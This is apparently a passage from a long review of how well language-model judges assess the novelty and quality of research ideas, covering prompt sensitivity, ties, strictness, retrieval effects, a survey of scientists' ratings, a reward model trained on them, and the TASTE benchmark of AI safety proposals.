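Reasoning effort mattered less than the prompt. Lowering it cost at most 7 points, and it raised GPT-5.4's pointwise score by 6.

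### "Judged as novel" and "novel"

The three short prompts produced the largest changes. P3 states that conference reviewers found one idea novel and the other not, and asks for the one "judged as novel". P4 doesn't mention reviewers and asks for "the one that is novel". P5 mentions the reviewers again but states that they judged one idea "more novel" than the other. None of the prompts reveals which idea the reviewers preferred, unlike a prompt about a school essay that includes an opinion of the essay.

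The table gives each judge's accuracy on the mixed pairs, with a tie counted as half right:

| Judge | Standard prompt | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 62.0% |
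| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% | 62.7% |

P3 was the best prompt for every judge. Its statement that reviewers did not find the other idea novel seems to be part of the reason, because P5 also mentions reviewers but did worse.

If ties count as wrong, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points between P3 and P4. It chose the paper's idea in 144 of the 154 pairs with P3 and in 63 with P4. There must therefore be at least 144 − 63 = 81 pairs, or 52.6%, in which it chose the paper's idea with P3 but not with P4. Its verdicts on those pairs differ, and they would still differ if some of the labels were wrong. In general:

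share of verdicts that differ ≥ |accuracy with one prompt − accuracy with the other|

The verdicts differed on 86 pairs (55.8%), only five more than the minimum, so GPT-5.4 chose the paper's idea with P4 but not with P3 in at most two pairs. Random variation would have changed verdicts in both directions, so it does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4 chose the machine-written idea 6 times with P3 and 76 times with P4.

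### The same ideas in one format

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether the gap between P3 and P4 arose because P4 made GPT-5.4 more susceptible to the style of machine-written abstracts. They had Opus 4.6 rewrite every idea, human or machine, as a plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap should have shrunk if style were the cause, but it grew to 68.2 points, with accuracy of 90.3% for P3 and 22.1% for P4. On pairs of human ideas, GPT-5.4's gap grew from about 7 points to 21.

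The style of the abstracts is therefore not the main cause. But rewriting them as plans leaves other differences in place. For example, a claim that a machine-written idea will unify a whole field remains in the plan, and P4 may lead GPT-5.4 to reward such broad claims. Rewriting can also remove the details that made a human idea original, which might explain why the gap grew.

### How much depends on the labels

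Sternlicht and colleagues warn that some labels in the mixed set may be wrong, because a generated idea could occasionally be more novel than its partner. But they argue that the instability doesn't depend on the labels, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

The arithmetic above confirms the first half of that reply. The second half assumes that the prompts contain the same question, but P3 and P4 differ slightly. Under P3 the judge predicts what reviewers thought, while under P4 it gives its own opinion. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that one idea is more novel and that reviewers preferred the other. But developers could reasonably use either prompt to measure novelty, so they still need to know that the results can differ this much.

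The labels favor P3 when prompts are compared, because the labels for the human ideas record exactly what P3 asks the judge to predict. P3 may also help the judge work out which idea comes from a real paper. Compared with the standard prompt, it raised accuracy by 7 to 23 points on the mixed pairs, but by at most 1.3 points on pairs of human ideas, with ties counted as half right. If P3 made the models better at assessing novelty in general, it should have helped with both kinds of pair. Its perfect score with Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that the prompt would help someone choose between two machine-written ideas.

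### Ties

With the standard prompt, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 35.1% of the mixed pairs. When it reached a verdict, it was right more often than wrong. Its accuracy was 57.1% with ties counted as half right and 39.6% with ties counted as wrong. The second figure is below chance only because of the ties.

Ties also explain much of Opus 4.6's drop in accuracy on pairs of human ideas. Between P3 and P4, its accuracy fell by 21 points with ties counted as wrong, but by 8.5 points with ties counted as half right. Its ties rose from 11.0% to 35.7%, so P4 often led it to call a tie rather than reverse its verdict. GPT-5.4's swing on the mixed pairs changes little with how ties are counted (52.6 or 49.0 points).

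Making fewer calls produces more ties. With one call in each order instead of three, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 53.9% of the mixed pairs. Researchers who report pairwise accuracy should therefore also report the number of ties and how they counted them.

### Strict and lenient judges

For pointwise verdicts, Sternlicht and colleagues report macro-F1. For the novel ideas, precision is the share of "novel" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of novel ideas the judge finds. The two combine into an F1 score:

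F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for novel ideas and the F1 score for ideas that aren't novel. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 reached 88.9 out of 100 on the mixed set. Its two F1 scores imply that it recognised 124 of the 154 novel ideas and wrongly accepted only 4 of the 154 machine-written ones. This is a strong result, but telling top papers from hasty ideas is easier than ranking good ideas. Removing the definition of novelty from the prompt raised its macro-F1 to 92.5.

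GPT-5.4 scored 70.5 because it was too strict. It accepted none of the machine-written ideas but rejected 84 of the 154 novel ones. Dropping the warnings against trivial combinations raised its score by 6.9 points, probably by making it more lenient. The same change lowered Opus 4.5's score by 8.2 points.

A similar pattern appears in judgements of whether an experiment can properly test its hypothesis. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, had 12 models assess 1,099 research proposals taken from ICLR papers, with labels based on reviewers' soundness scores. A second prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong:

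| | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict prompt, average of 12 models | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models approve far fewer proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and weak proposals was 17.8 points before the change and 16.3 after. GPT-5.4 was already fairly strict, and the strict prompt made it reject everything, so its macro-F1 fell from 69.6 to 29.4. Opus 4.6 had been too lenient, and its macro-F1 rose from 60.2 to 69.1. The overall pattern was the same when 12 researchers assessed 327 of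 the proposals without seeing any results.

A shift in the pass mark explains how the same prompt can help one judge and harm another when they judge ideas one at a time. It doesn't explain the reversals in pairwise judging, because a judge choosing between two ideas has no pass mark.

### Related papers can mislead in both directions

To show judges relevant earlier papers, Sternlicht and colleagues had Opus 4.6 list each idea's main contributions and write five search queries, then gave the judges the best match for each. On the mixed pairs, this raised the accuracy of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points each, with ties counted as half right. The accuracy of the other four judges changed by between −4.2 and +0.3 points.

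The papers turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct pointwise verdicts on the mixed set into mistakes. Its F1 scores imply that they also corrected about 25 mistakes, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the harmful cases and found errors in both directions.

Reading some papers led the model to judge a novel idea unoriginal. The idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, and its reviewers had praised the combination. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 recognised both methods and still called the combination new. After reading a separate paper on each method, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

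Providing related papers led GPT-5.4 to accept an unoriginal idea as novel. The idea, written by a machine, was to model taste and smell using images, text, audio and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed it as a broad mixture of known parts. After reading five related papers, it found that none covered the whole mixture and changed its verdict. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

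Vague ideas benefit most when a judge mistakes a failure to find similar work for evidence of novelty. Li and Chen had a judge compare 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with a model's rewrites of earlier versions, which it wrote without consulting the literature. On novelty, the judge preferred the researchers' idea 19 times and the rewrite 3 times. When the judge could look up related work, it preferred the researchers' idea 13 times and the rewrite 9 times. Searches found similar work for the researchers' specific claims, while several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match any paper. With so few pairs, the change could be due to chance.

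Li and Chen propose that a judge treat a claim as unsupported if no paper matches it. That would stop vague claims from passing unchallenged, but a new claim won't match any paper either, so the judge also has to check whether the claim is specific enough for a search to have found a match.

Better searching may not be enough to make novelty verdicts reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 78 on the mixed set, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Because both the model and the search method changed, the comparison doesn't show how much searching helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Ho and colleagues also tested a literature-based evaluator, which approved 65.7% of weak proposals even at its strictest setting.

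*Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (2025), however, reports that retrieval helped when models had to pick the more novel of two papers. But the study counted the more recent paper in each pair as the more novel one, and related papers can help a judge guess an idea's date.

### Two purpose-built checkers

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two systems designed to assess novelty. Idea Novelty Checker finds papers, ranks them by relevance and compares the idea with the top ten. Shahid (2025) reported in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* that this checker agreed with the reference labels about 13% more than existing methods. The other checker, which is part of a system called the AI Scientist that automates research, searches repeatedly until it reaches a verdict.

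Both lost to an ordinary prompt with low reasoning effort and no search. Shahid is also an author of the new study, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the checker. Scores are macro-F1, and costs are for judging the whole mixed set:

| Model | Method | Human ideas | Mixed set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary prompt | 73.9 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | 64.2 | $30.66 |
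| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI Scientist | 65.2 | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary prompt | 72.6 | 76.6 | $4.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Idea Novelty Checker | 52.1 | 52.6 | $31.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | AI Scientist | 48.1 | 48.1 | $28.41 |

The checkers may have done worse than the ordinary prompt partly because one was too strict for this test and the other too lenient. With GPT-5.4 on the mixed set, the F1 scores imply that the AI Scientist's checker rated only 23 of the 308 ideas novel, all correctly. Idea Novelty Checker rated about 259 novel, although only 154 were. Both ran with their original settings, while the ordinary prompt described the standard used for the labels, which was novelty sufficient for a top conference. Adjusting each checker's strictness on a few labelled examples might close some of the gap. Both also rely on retrieved papers, which can mislead them as described above.

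### Comparing two idea generators

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two systems produces more novel ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues simulated this by comparing ideas from Opus 4.5 with those from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with those from GPT-5.1. Changing the prompt altered about a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which they could have measured by repeating the same prompt.

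The effect of the prompt on the final comparison depended on the judge. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38.3% of the time with the standard prompt and 66.9% with P3. Ties counted as no win, so part of the increase may come from Sonnet 4.5 declaring fewer ties. With the GPT judges, the stronger system's win rate moved by at most 7.1 points and stayed between 60% and 71% across prompts. This was true even for GPT-5.4, whose verdicts changed so much on the mixed pairs. A developer can't tell in advance how much a judge's results depend on the prompt, but running the comparison with three or four reasonable prompts would show whether the wording changes the winner.

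## Scientists rate ideas derived from their own papers

Sinhahajari and colleagues collected their RQ-Bench verdicts from two experts at a time, so one person's taste could change the result. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Each scientist rated ideas that language models had produced from the background to one of the scientist's own papers. The study has also appeared as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, which refers to how seldom models propose that something has no effect.

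### From preprint to rating

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints (papers shared before peer review) posted after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's factual background, the puzzle it addressed and its authors' hypotheses. In one paper, the puzzle was why studies disagree about how gut bacteria affect the lifespan of fruit flies, and the hypothesis was that the bacteria shorten life on a protein-rich diet and extend it on a protein-poor one.

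The researchers discarded any background that contained a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses. They then gave the background and the puzzle to 26 models, which proposed their own hypotheses. For the flies, o4-mini suggested that bacteria shorten life by speeding up the breakdown of the intestinal barrier in old age.

Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. After passing a short test on the definitions, the author rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how easily an experiment could test it) and probability of being true. The author also rated how likely they would be to pursue it, which the study calls favourability of adoption, from 1 to 7. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

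Novelty here meant going beyond the supplied background, which is easier than being new to the field. An author who had seen an idea elsewhere may still have rated it lower.

### Scores that bunch above the middle

Three models judged the same hypotheses with the same definitions and scales: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. Deep Research's scores were closest to the scientists', and the models matched the scientists best on probability.

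The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often used the extremes. Telling the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea was clearly poor or excellent raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

A made-up example shows how this hides bad ideas:

| Idea | Scientist's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
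| D | 7 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 7 |

Despite the high correlation of 0.90, a team that keeps every idea scoring 5 or more would keep A and B, which the scientist considers poor. Raising the cut-off to 7 would remove A and B but also C, and no cut-off can separate C from A.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found a similar tendency not to reject ideas. The models received a scoring guide, an idea and related papers, and none correctly identified any idea in the lowest category of novelty. According to the paper, the models look for some novelty in every idea, even when there is none.

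### Which of two ideas a scientist preferred

One scientist's 5 may mean the same as another's 7, so Bao and colleagues also converted the ratings into preferences between ideas rated by the same scientist. Suppose a scientist rates five ideas 8, 6, 6, 4 and 2 for novelty. Comparing neighbours gives three preferences (8 over 6, 6 over 4 and 4 over 2) and a tie, which the researchers dropped. They left out comparisons such as 8 with 2 because the others already imply them.

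The test set contained 5,000 such pairs. Both ideas in a pair address the same puzzle, so a judge gets no credit for noticing that some puzzles lead to better ideas. Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest ideas to tell apart, so the accuracies below are probably lower than they would be for random pairs.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
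| DeepSeek R1, separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Deep Research, separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Deep Research, direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

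Most of the results for separate scores look worse than guessing, but ties explain much of this. The scientist always preferred one idea, so giving both the same score counts as wrong. If Gemini gave equal scores on 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right 30% of the time, which is its result for novelty.

Direct comparison left no room for ties, and accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%. With 5,000 pairs, even 53% is very unlikely to be luck. However, the verdicts changed significantly when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. "Is A better than B?" and "Is B worse than A?" should get the same answer, but they often didn't. Bao and colleagues therefore doubt that the higher accuracy reflects real skill.

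A judge that reaches 61% accuracy despite inconsistent verdicts is probably detecting something the scientists care about, because inconsistency normally pulls accuracy toward 50%. But if the preferred idea usually came in the same position, position bias could raise the accuracy. Running every pair in both orders would rule this out.

The correlations also suggest some modest skill. If two sets of scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, they put this share of random pairs in the same order:

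share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.35, the highest correlation any judge could have reached in the study, the share is 61%.

### Measures computed from the text

Bao and colleagues also tested several cheaper measures of novelty, most of which calculate how far an idea departs from the background:

- Word overlap is the share of two-word or three-word sequences that the idea and the background have in common. Less overlap counts as more novelty.
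- Semantic distance is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings.
- Perplexity is how unpredictable the idea is to a language model that has just read the background.
- Entailment is how strongly the background implies the idea. Weaker entailment counts as more novelty.

Given pairs of ideas, all of these measures were close to chance at predicting which one the scientist found more novel. GraphEval, a trained system that judges an idea partly by the ideas most similar to it, was also close to chance. A likely reason is that these measures respond to wording and subject matter. For example, restating the background in unusual words lowers the overlap without adding an idea.

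Four language models' perplexities correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.94 but had almost no relationship to the scientists' novelty ratings. Automatic measures can therefore agree closely without measuring what experts mean by novelty. The ideas these scientists found novel were also not noticeably less predictable, which gives less reason to worry that a judge that favors predictable wording will underrate new ideas.

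### What searching and personas added

Deep Research was the only judge that looked up earlier work, and it agreed best with the scientists. But it is a different model from the other two judges, so its lead may not be due to searching alone.

The researchers also gave the judge a persona by adding the scientist's own hypotheses to the prompt. This helped in most settings, though not significantly with Deep Research. The persona reduced Deep Research's accuracy on novelty when the papers it found and the scientist's hypotheses supported different conclusions about what was new.

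Scientists rated ideas close to their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. A persona may therefore help a judge predict the ratings by showing which ideas are close to the scientist's own hypotheses, without making the judge any better at assessing the ideas.

### Higher novelty scores for machine-written ideas

In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, judges without personas scored both the authors' hypotheses and the models'. As mentioned earlier, the models' hypotheses scored higher for novelty, by 18% with DeepSeek R1 and 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The authors' hypotheses scored 2 to 4% higher for feasibility and probability, which could be chance.

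The novelty gap may have causes other than a bias toward machine-written text. The generation prompt told the models to be creative and propose untested ideas. The background came from the paper's introduction, which usually leads up to the paper's own hypothesis, so that hypothesis may seem less of a departure from the background. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that human experts also rated machine-written ideas as more novel, by about 0.63 points over the human ideas' average of about 4.5. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey rated only the machine-written hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the judges were wrong.

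### A reward model trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then used the ratings to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, as a reward model. It reads a hypothesis and produces one score each for novelty, feasibility and probability. For each pair in the training data, the loss on a quality is:

loss = −ln σ(Δ − λ × m)

Here Δ is the model's score for the idea the scientist preferred minus its score for the other idea, m is the difference between the scientist's two ratings, and σ is the logistic function. The parameter λ controls how much m matters. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose Δ is 2 and λ is 1. If the scientist's ratings differed by one point, the loss is 0.31. If they differed by five points, it is 3.05, so training pushes the model much harder to widen the gap between its scores.

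When the researchers trained the model on every possible pair, it was right on about 90% of the training pairs but on fewer than 60% of new ones, so they kept only the neighbouring pairs.

The abstract reports that the trained model beats state-of-the-art models "by up to 27%". This is a relative gain over existing general-purpose reward models. Across the three qualities, the biology model averaged 66% and the best existing reward model 52%, a difference of 14 points, or 27% of 52. The biology model's lead over Deep Research was smaller, at 6 points. Deep Research averaged about 60% by direct comparison, although its figure covers all fields.

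Results also depended on how much data a field had. The chemistry model, trained on few examples, reached 60% on novelty but only 48% on feasibility.

The trained models also had the advantage of seeing the scientist's own hypotheses in their prompts. In the study's regressions, a 0.2 increase in an idea's similarity to those hypotheses was associated with a novelty rating 0.63 points lower, so some of the reward model's accuracy could come from measuring that similarity. Ranking the ideas by their distance from those hypotheses would be a simple way to find out how much. Anyone using the model as it was trained would also need to supply a scientist's hypotheses about the same puzzle.

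### How consistent people are

Only one author normally rated each set of ideas, so the survey can't show how often two experts would agree. Bao and colleagues instead measured agreement in reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They compared two papers from the same conference using the scores from each paper's Reviewer 1, for example, and then again using the scores from each paper's Reviewer 2. The same paper scored higher in both comparisons 61.0% of the time.

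The biology and social science models exceed this figure on all three qualities. Deep Research's direct comparisons match it on novelty and probability, although the paper says LLM judges fall below it.

But a judge could score higher than 61%. By the formula above, 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between reviewers. By the square-root rule, a perfect judge would correlate with single reviewers' scores at √0.34 = 0.58 and agree with them on about 70% of pairs. If scientists rating hypotheses were exactly as consistent as these reviewers, the biology model's 69% on novelty would be almost as high as a perfect judge's score.

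The scientists may be more consistent than the reviewers were. The two papers in a comparison usually had different reviewers, so a lenient reviewer on one paper could reverse the order. In the survey, the same scientist rated both ideas. Reviewers also scored whole papers rather than the novelty of a hypothesis. Asking two co-authors to rate the same five ideas would give a much better benchmark.

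### Who answered, and what they valued

About 6% of the invited scientists took part. They resembled the rest in field, publications, citations, career length and how much of their past work involved AI. Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of scientist barely changed the results of the main regression. These checks can't show whether scientists with strong opinions about AI were more likely to respond. The scientists knew that a model had generated every idea they rated. A general dislike of AI would lower all five of a scientist's ratings without changing which ideas they preferred, but it could distort the correlations.

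Familiarity affects the labels more directly. Scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the ideas' ratings on the three qualities. An author knows the puzzle better than almost anyone but has already chosen an answer to it, so an outside expert might judge a rival explanation more fairly.

Willingness to pursue an idea is also a poor label for novelty or insight, because scientists cared more about whether the idea was likely to be true. One extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, while an extra point of feasibility raised it by 0.13 and one of novelty by 0.12. Scientists would therefore tend to choose an idea rated 4 for novelty and 6 for probability over one rated 8 for novelty and 4 for probability. The second idea's 4 extra points of novelty add 0.48 points of willingness, but the first idea's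 2 extra points of probability add 0.62.

Scientists rated the probability of hypotheses under instructions that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". But a true insight can seem unlikely until someone tests it, so a model trained to predict these ratings may learn to underrate the surprising truths that a search for insight is meant to find.

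## AI safety research proposals judged by researchers and models

Bao and colleagues' survey had only one rater for each set of hypotheses. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had four researchers rate every proposal. On first reading, the researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then looked for the ratings that other researchers would confirm, and tested 19 models on those.

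The proposals are for experiments in AI safety, the study of how to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. The researchers rated overall quality, of which novelty is only one part.

### Three proposals out of every eighty

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows on a four-month programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have led to it. The team added some of their own and ended up with 45 questions. One was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of.

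Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question, in 20 groups of four. Several rounds of filtering cut the 80 to three:

1. Opus 4.6 graded the proposals, and the best of each group of four went through.
2. A model scored how closely each of the remaining 20 resembled one of the human-written proposals, as a rough measure of quality.
3. A Claude agent picked three, using those scores and aiming for variety, with some feedback from people.
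4. A model rewrote each of the three ten times and kept the best version.

This left 135 proposals. The researchers never saw the rejected ones.

### Rating, discussing and revising

The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Each proposal received overall scores from four of them, on a scale where 1 meant a typical LLM idea, 3 an idea at the level of a research trainee, and 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal.

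The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed the same five questions for an hour, and then each person revised their own scores. They didn't have to agree.

People who have just talked to each other will tend to agree, as the SummEval experts may have done after seeing their colleagues' scores. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to:

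| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion. The reported rise from 53% to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the strong-confidence preferences after it. Keeping only strong-confidence preferences accounts for 6 of the 15 points, and discussion accounts for the other 9. Each of the two strong-confidence figures is based on about 60 to 75 comparisons, so the 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

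Discussion may still have an effect that pooling opinions doesn't. When Baig and colleagues averaged two discussion partners' first scores, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than before. But this comparison is also small.

The filtering matters because 53% agreement leaves a judge very little to predict. If scores follow a normal distribution, the scores of two researchers who agree on 53% of pairs correlate at about 0.09. By the square-root rule, a perfect judge would correlate with one researcher at 0.31 and match about 60% of that researcher's preferences. On the unfiltered ratings, 60% would therefore be an excellent result, and it would take a very large number of pairs to tell an excellent judge from a mediocre one.

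Among strong-confidence preferences after discussion, raising the minimum gap between the two scores from one point to two also increased agreement, from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. On those pairs, the same change increased agreement from 64% to 79%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

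Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
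| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Fable 5 also devised the categories, so the shares are approximate. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which a conversation can often fix. The top two causes are harder to resolve. In one discussion, the first researcher liked a proposal because it was the simplest first step, while the second thought it lacked novelty. Both explained their reasons and kept their original rankings.

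If two experts weigh novelty differently, no single label is correct for both, and neither more careful reading nor a better judge would change that.

Baig and colleagues had earlier evidence that their own judgment of proposals might be unreliable. In December 2025 they picked what they considered the best two of 40 machine-written proposals and entered them in the fellowship's real selection meeting, without saying who had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

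### Building the 92 pairs

Requiring strong confidence, discussion and a two-point gap left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. A single unusual score can cause this. If a researcher gives one proposal a 5 and thirty others a 3, that proposal appears in thirty pairs. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. In 18 of these pairs, both proposals are for the same question, and in the other 74 they are for different questions.

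Each pair's label comes from one researcher. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three people supplied 79. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how well a model predicts the taste of three researchers, although others checked their labels.

That check was partly a simulation, because often no other researcher had rated both proposals when the two answered different questions. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues picked at random one of the scores from the two researchers who had rated it but hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label. They counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred and excluded ties.

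For example, suppose the label favours proposal A over proposal B. The other researchers gave A a 4 and a 2, and gave B a 3 and a 2. There are four ways to pair one of A's scores with one of B's. Two pairs favour A (4 against 3, and 4 against 2), one favours B (2 against 3) and one is a tie. Excluding the tie, agreement is two out of three.

This method gave 77% agreement on 85 of the pairs. The other seven produced only ties, and counting them as half right would lower the figure to 75%. Baig and colleagues think the method slightly underestimates agreement, because the two scores can come from people who use the scale differently. Using only pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals gives 83%, the figure in their summary, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

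The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When the team removed pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. The team also used the same ratings to show that the filters worked and to estimate agreement after filtering. If they chose the filters partly because agreement came out high, chance inflated the estimate.

A perfect judge would score higher than 77%. If every pair has a right answer, and the label and the other researchers' verdict are each right with probability a, independently, then they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This is 77% when a is 0.87, so a judge that was always right would match 87% of the labels. The labels come from confident researchers and are probably more reliable than the verdicts used to check them, so a perfect judge may match more than 87%.

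### Nineteen models

The models came out between October 2025 and July 2026. Each one read the researchers' rating guide and two proposals, and estimated the probability that a particular, anonymous researcher had scored the first one higher. Baig and colleagues averaged the estimates over both orders, and over versions with and without the original questions. The second column of results leaves out the 40 pairs that contain one of the four most repeated proposals:

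| Judge | All 92 pairs | 52 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimated) | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 27% |

The range on the full set of pairs is 41% to 60%. Fable 5 differs from the researchers by 17 points on the full set but by only 8 on the 52 pairs.

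Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored one proposal at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model gained from extra reasoning in both settings.

The rating guide also affected scores. Without it, Fable 5 scored 46% even at maximum effort. Adding examples of researchers' past verdicts to the guide raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, the highest of these results, but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. According to Baig and colleagues, models often used the examples to derive crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher liked. Opus 5 scored much higher, at 62%, when the prompt asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction. As with Sternlicht and colleagues' prompts, wording can change which model scores highest.

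Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by 4 to 25 points on average, with Qwen3.7-Max changing the most. Not all of Qwen's change was position bias, because its probabilities moved by 16 points when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Fable 5's moved by 4 points whether or not the order was swapped. The models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46), even though averaging over both orders should have cancelled any consistent preference for one position.

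The researchers whose scores produced the 77% had an advantage over the models because they had discussed the proposals with a partner. Before discussion, researchers' strong-confidence preferences with a two-point gap matched other researchers' preferences only 59% of the time on pairs from different questions, about the same as Fable 5's score. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they don't show that Fable 5 equals a researcher working alone. Checking the researchers' first scores against the final labels would test that, and the data already exist.

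Sherburn found in *TasteVal* (2026) that the best model beat the expert baseline at choosing experiments. That is a separate skill, so a low score here doesn't necessarily mean a model is poor at research in general.

### The margin around chance

If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guessed would have a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 10.2 points

A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every model tested scored in that range. Fable 5 scored 60%, or about 55 correct pairs, and a guessing model would get at least that many 4% of the time. But Fable 5 had the best score of 19 models, and if 19 independent models all guessed, the best of them would get at least 55 pairs right about half the time. Fable 5's score rose steadily with reasoning effort, which is better evidence of skill than the score alone.

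Repeated proposals widen the margin, because a model that misjudges one proposal can get all ten of its pairs wrong. Four proposals appear ten times each, in 40 separate pairs. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two pairs that share one of these four. Treating the other 52 pairs as independent, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(0.25 × (52 + 40 × (1 + 9ρ))) / 92

With ρ at 0.3, the margin of error is 15 points, the same as for 42 independent pairs. The true margin would be wider, since many of the other 46 proposals also appear more than once. As an example of how repetition can affect a score, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% overall, but the results imply that it got about three-quarters of the 40 pairs right and only 40% of the other 52.

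### Answering the question too well

The rating guide instructed the researchers to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge the idea itself. The models received the same instruction but often did not follow it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

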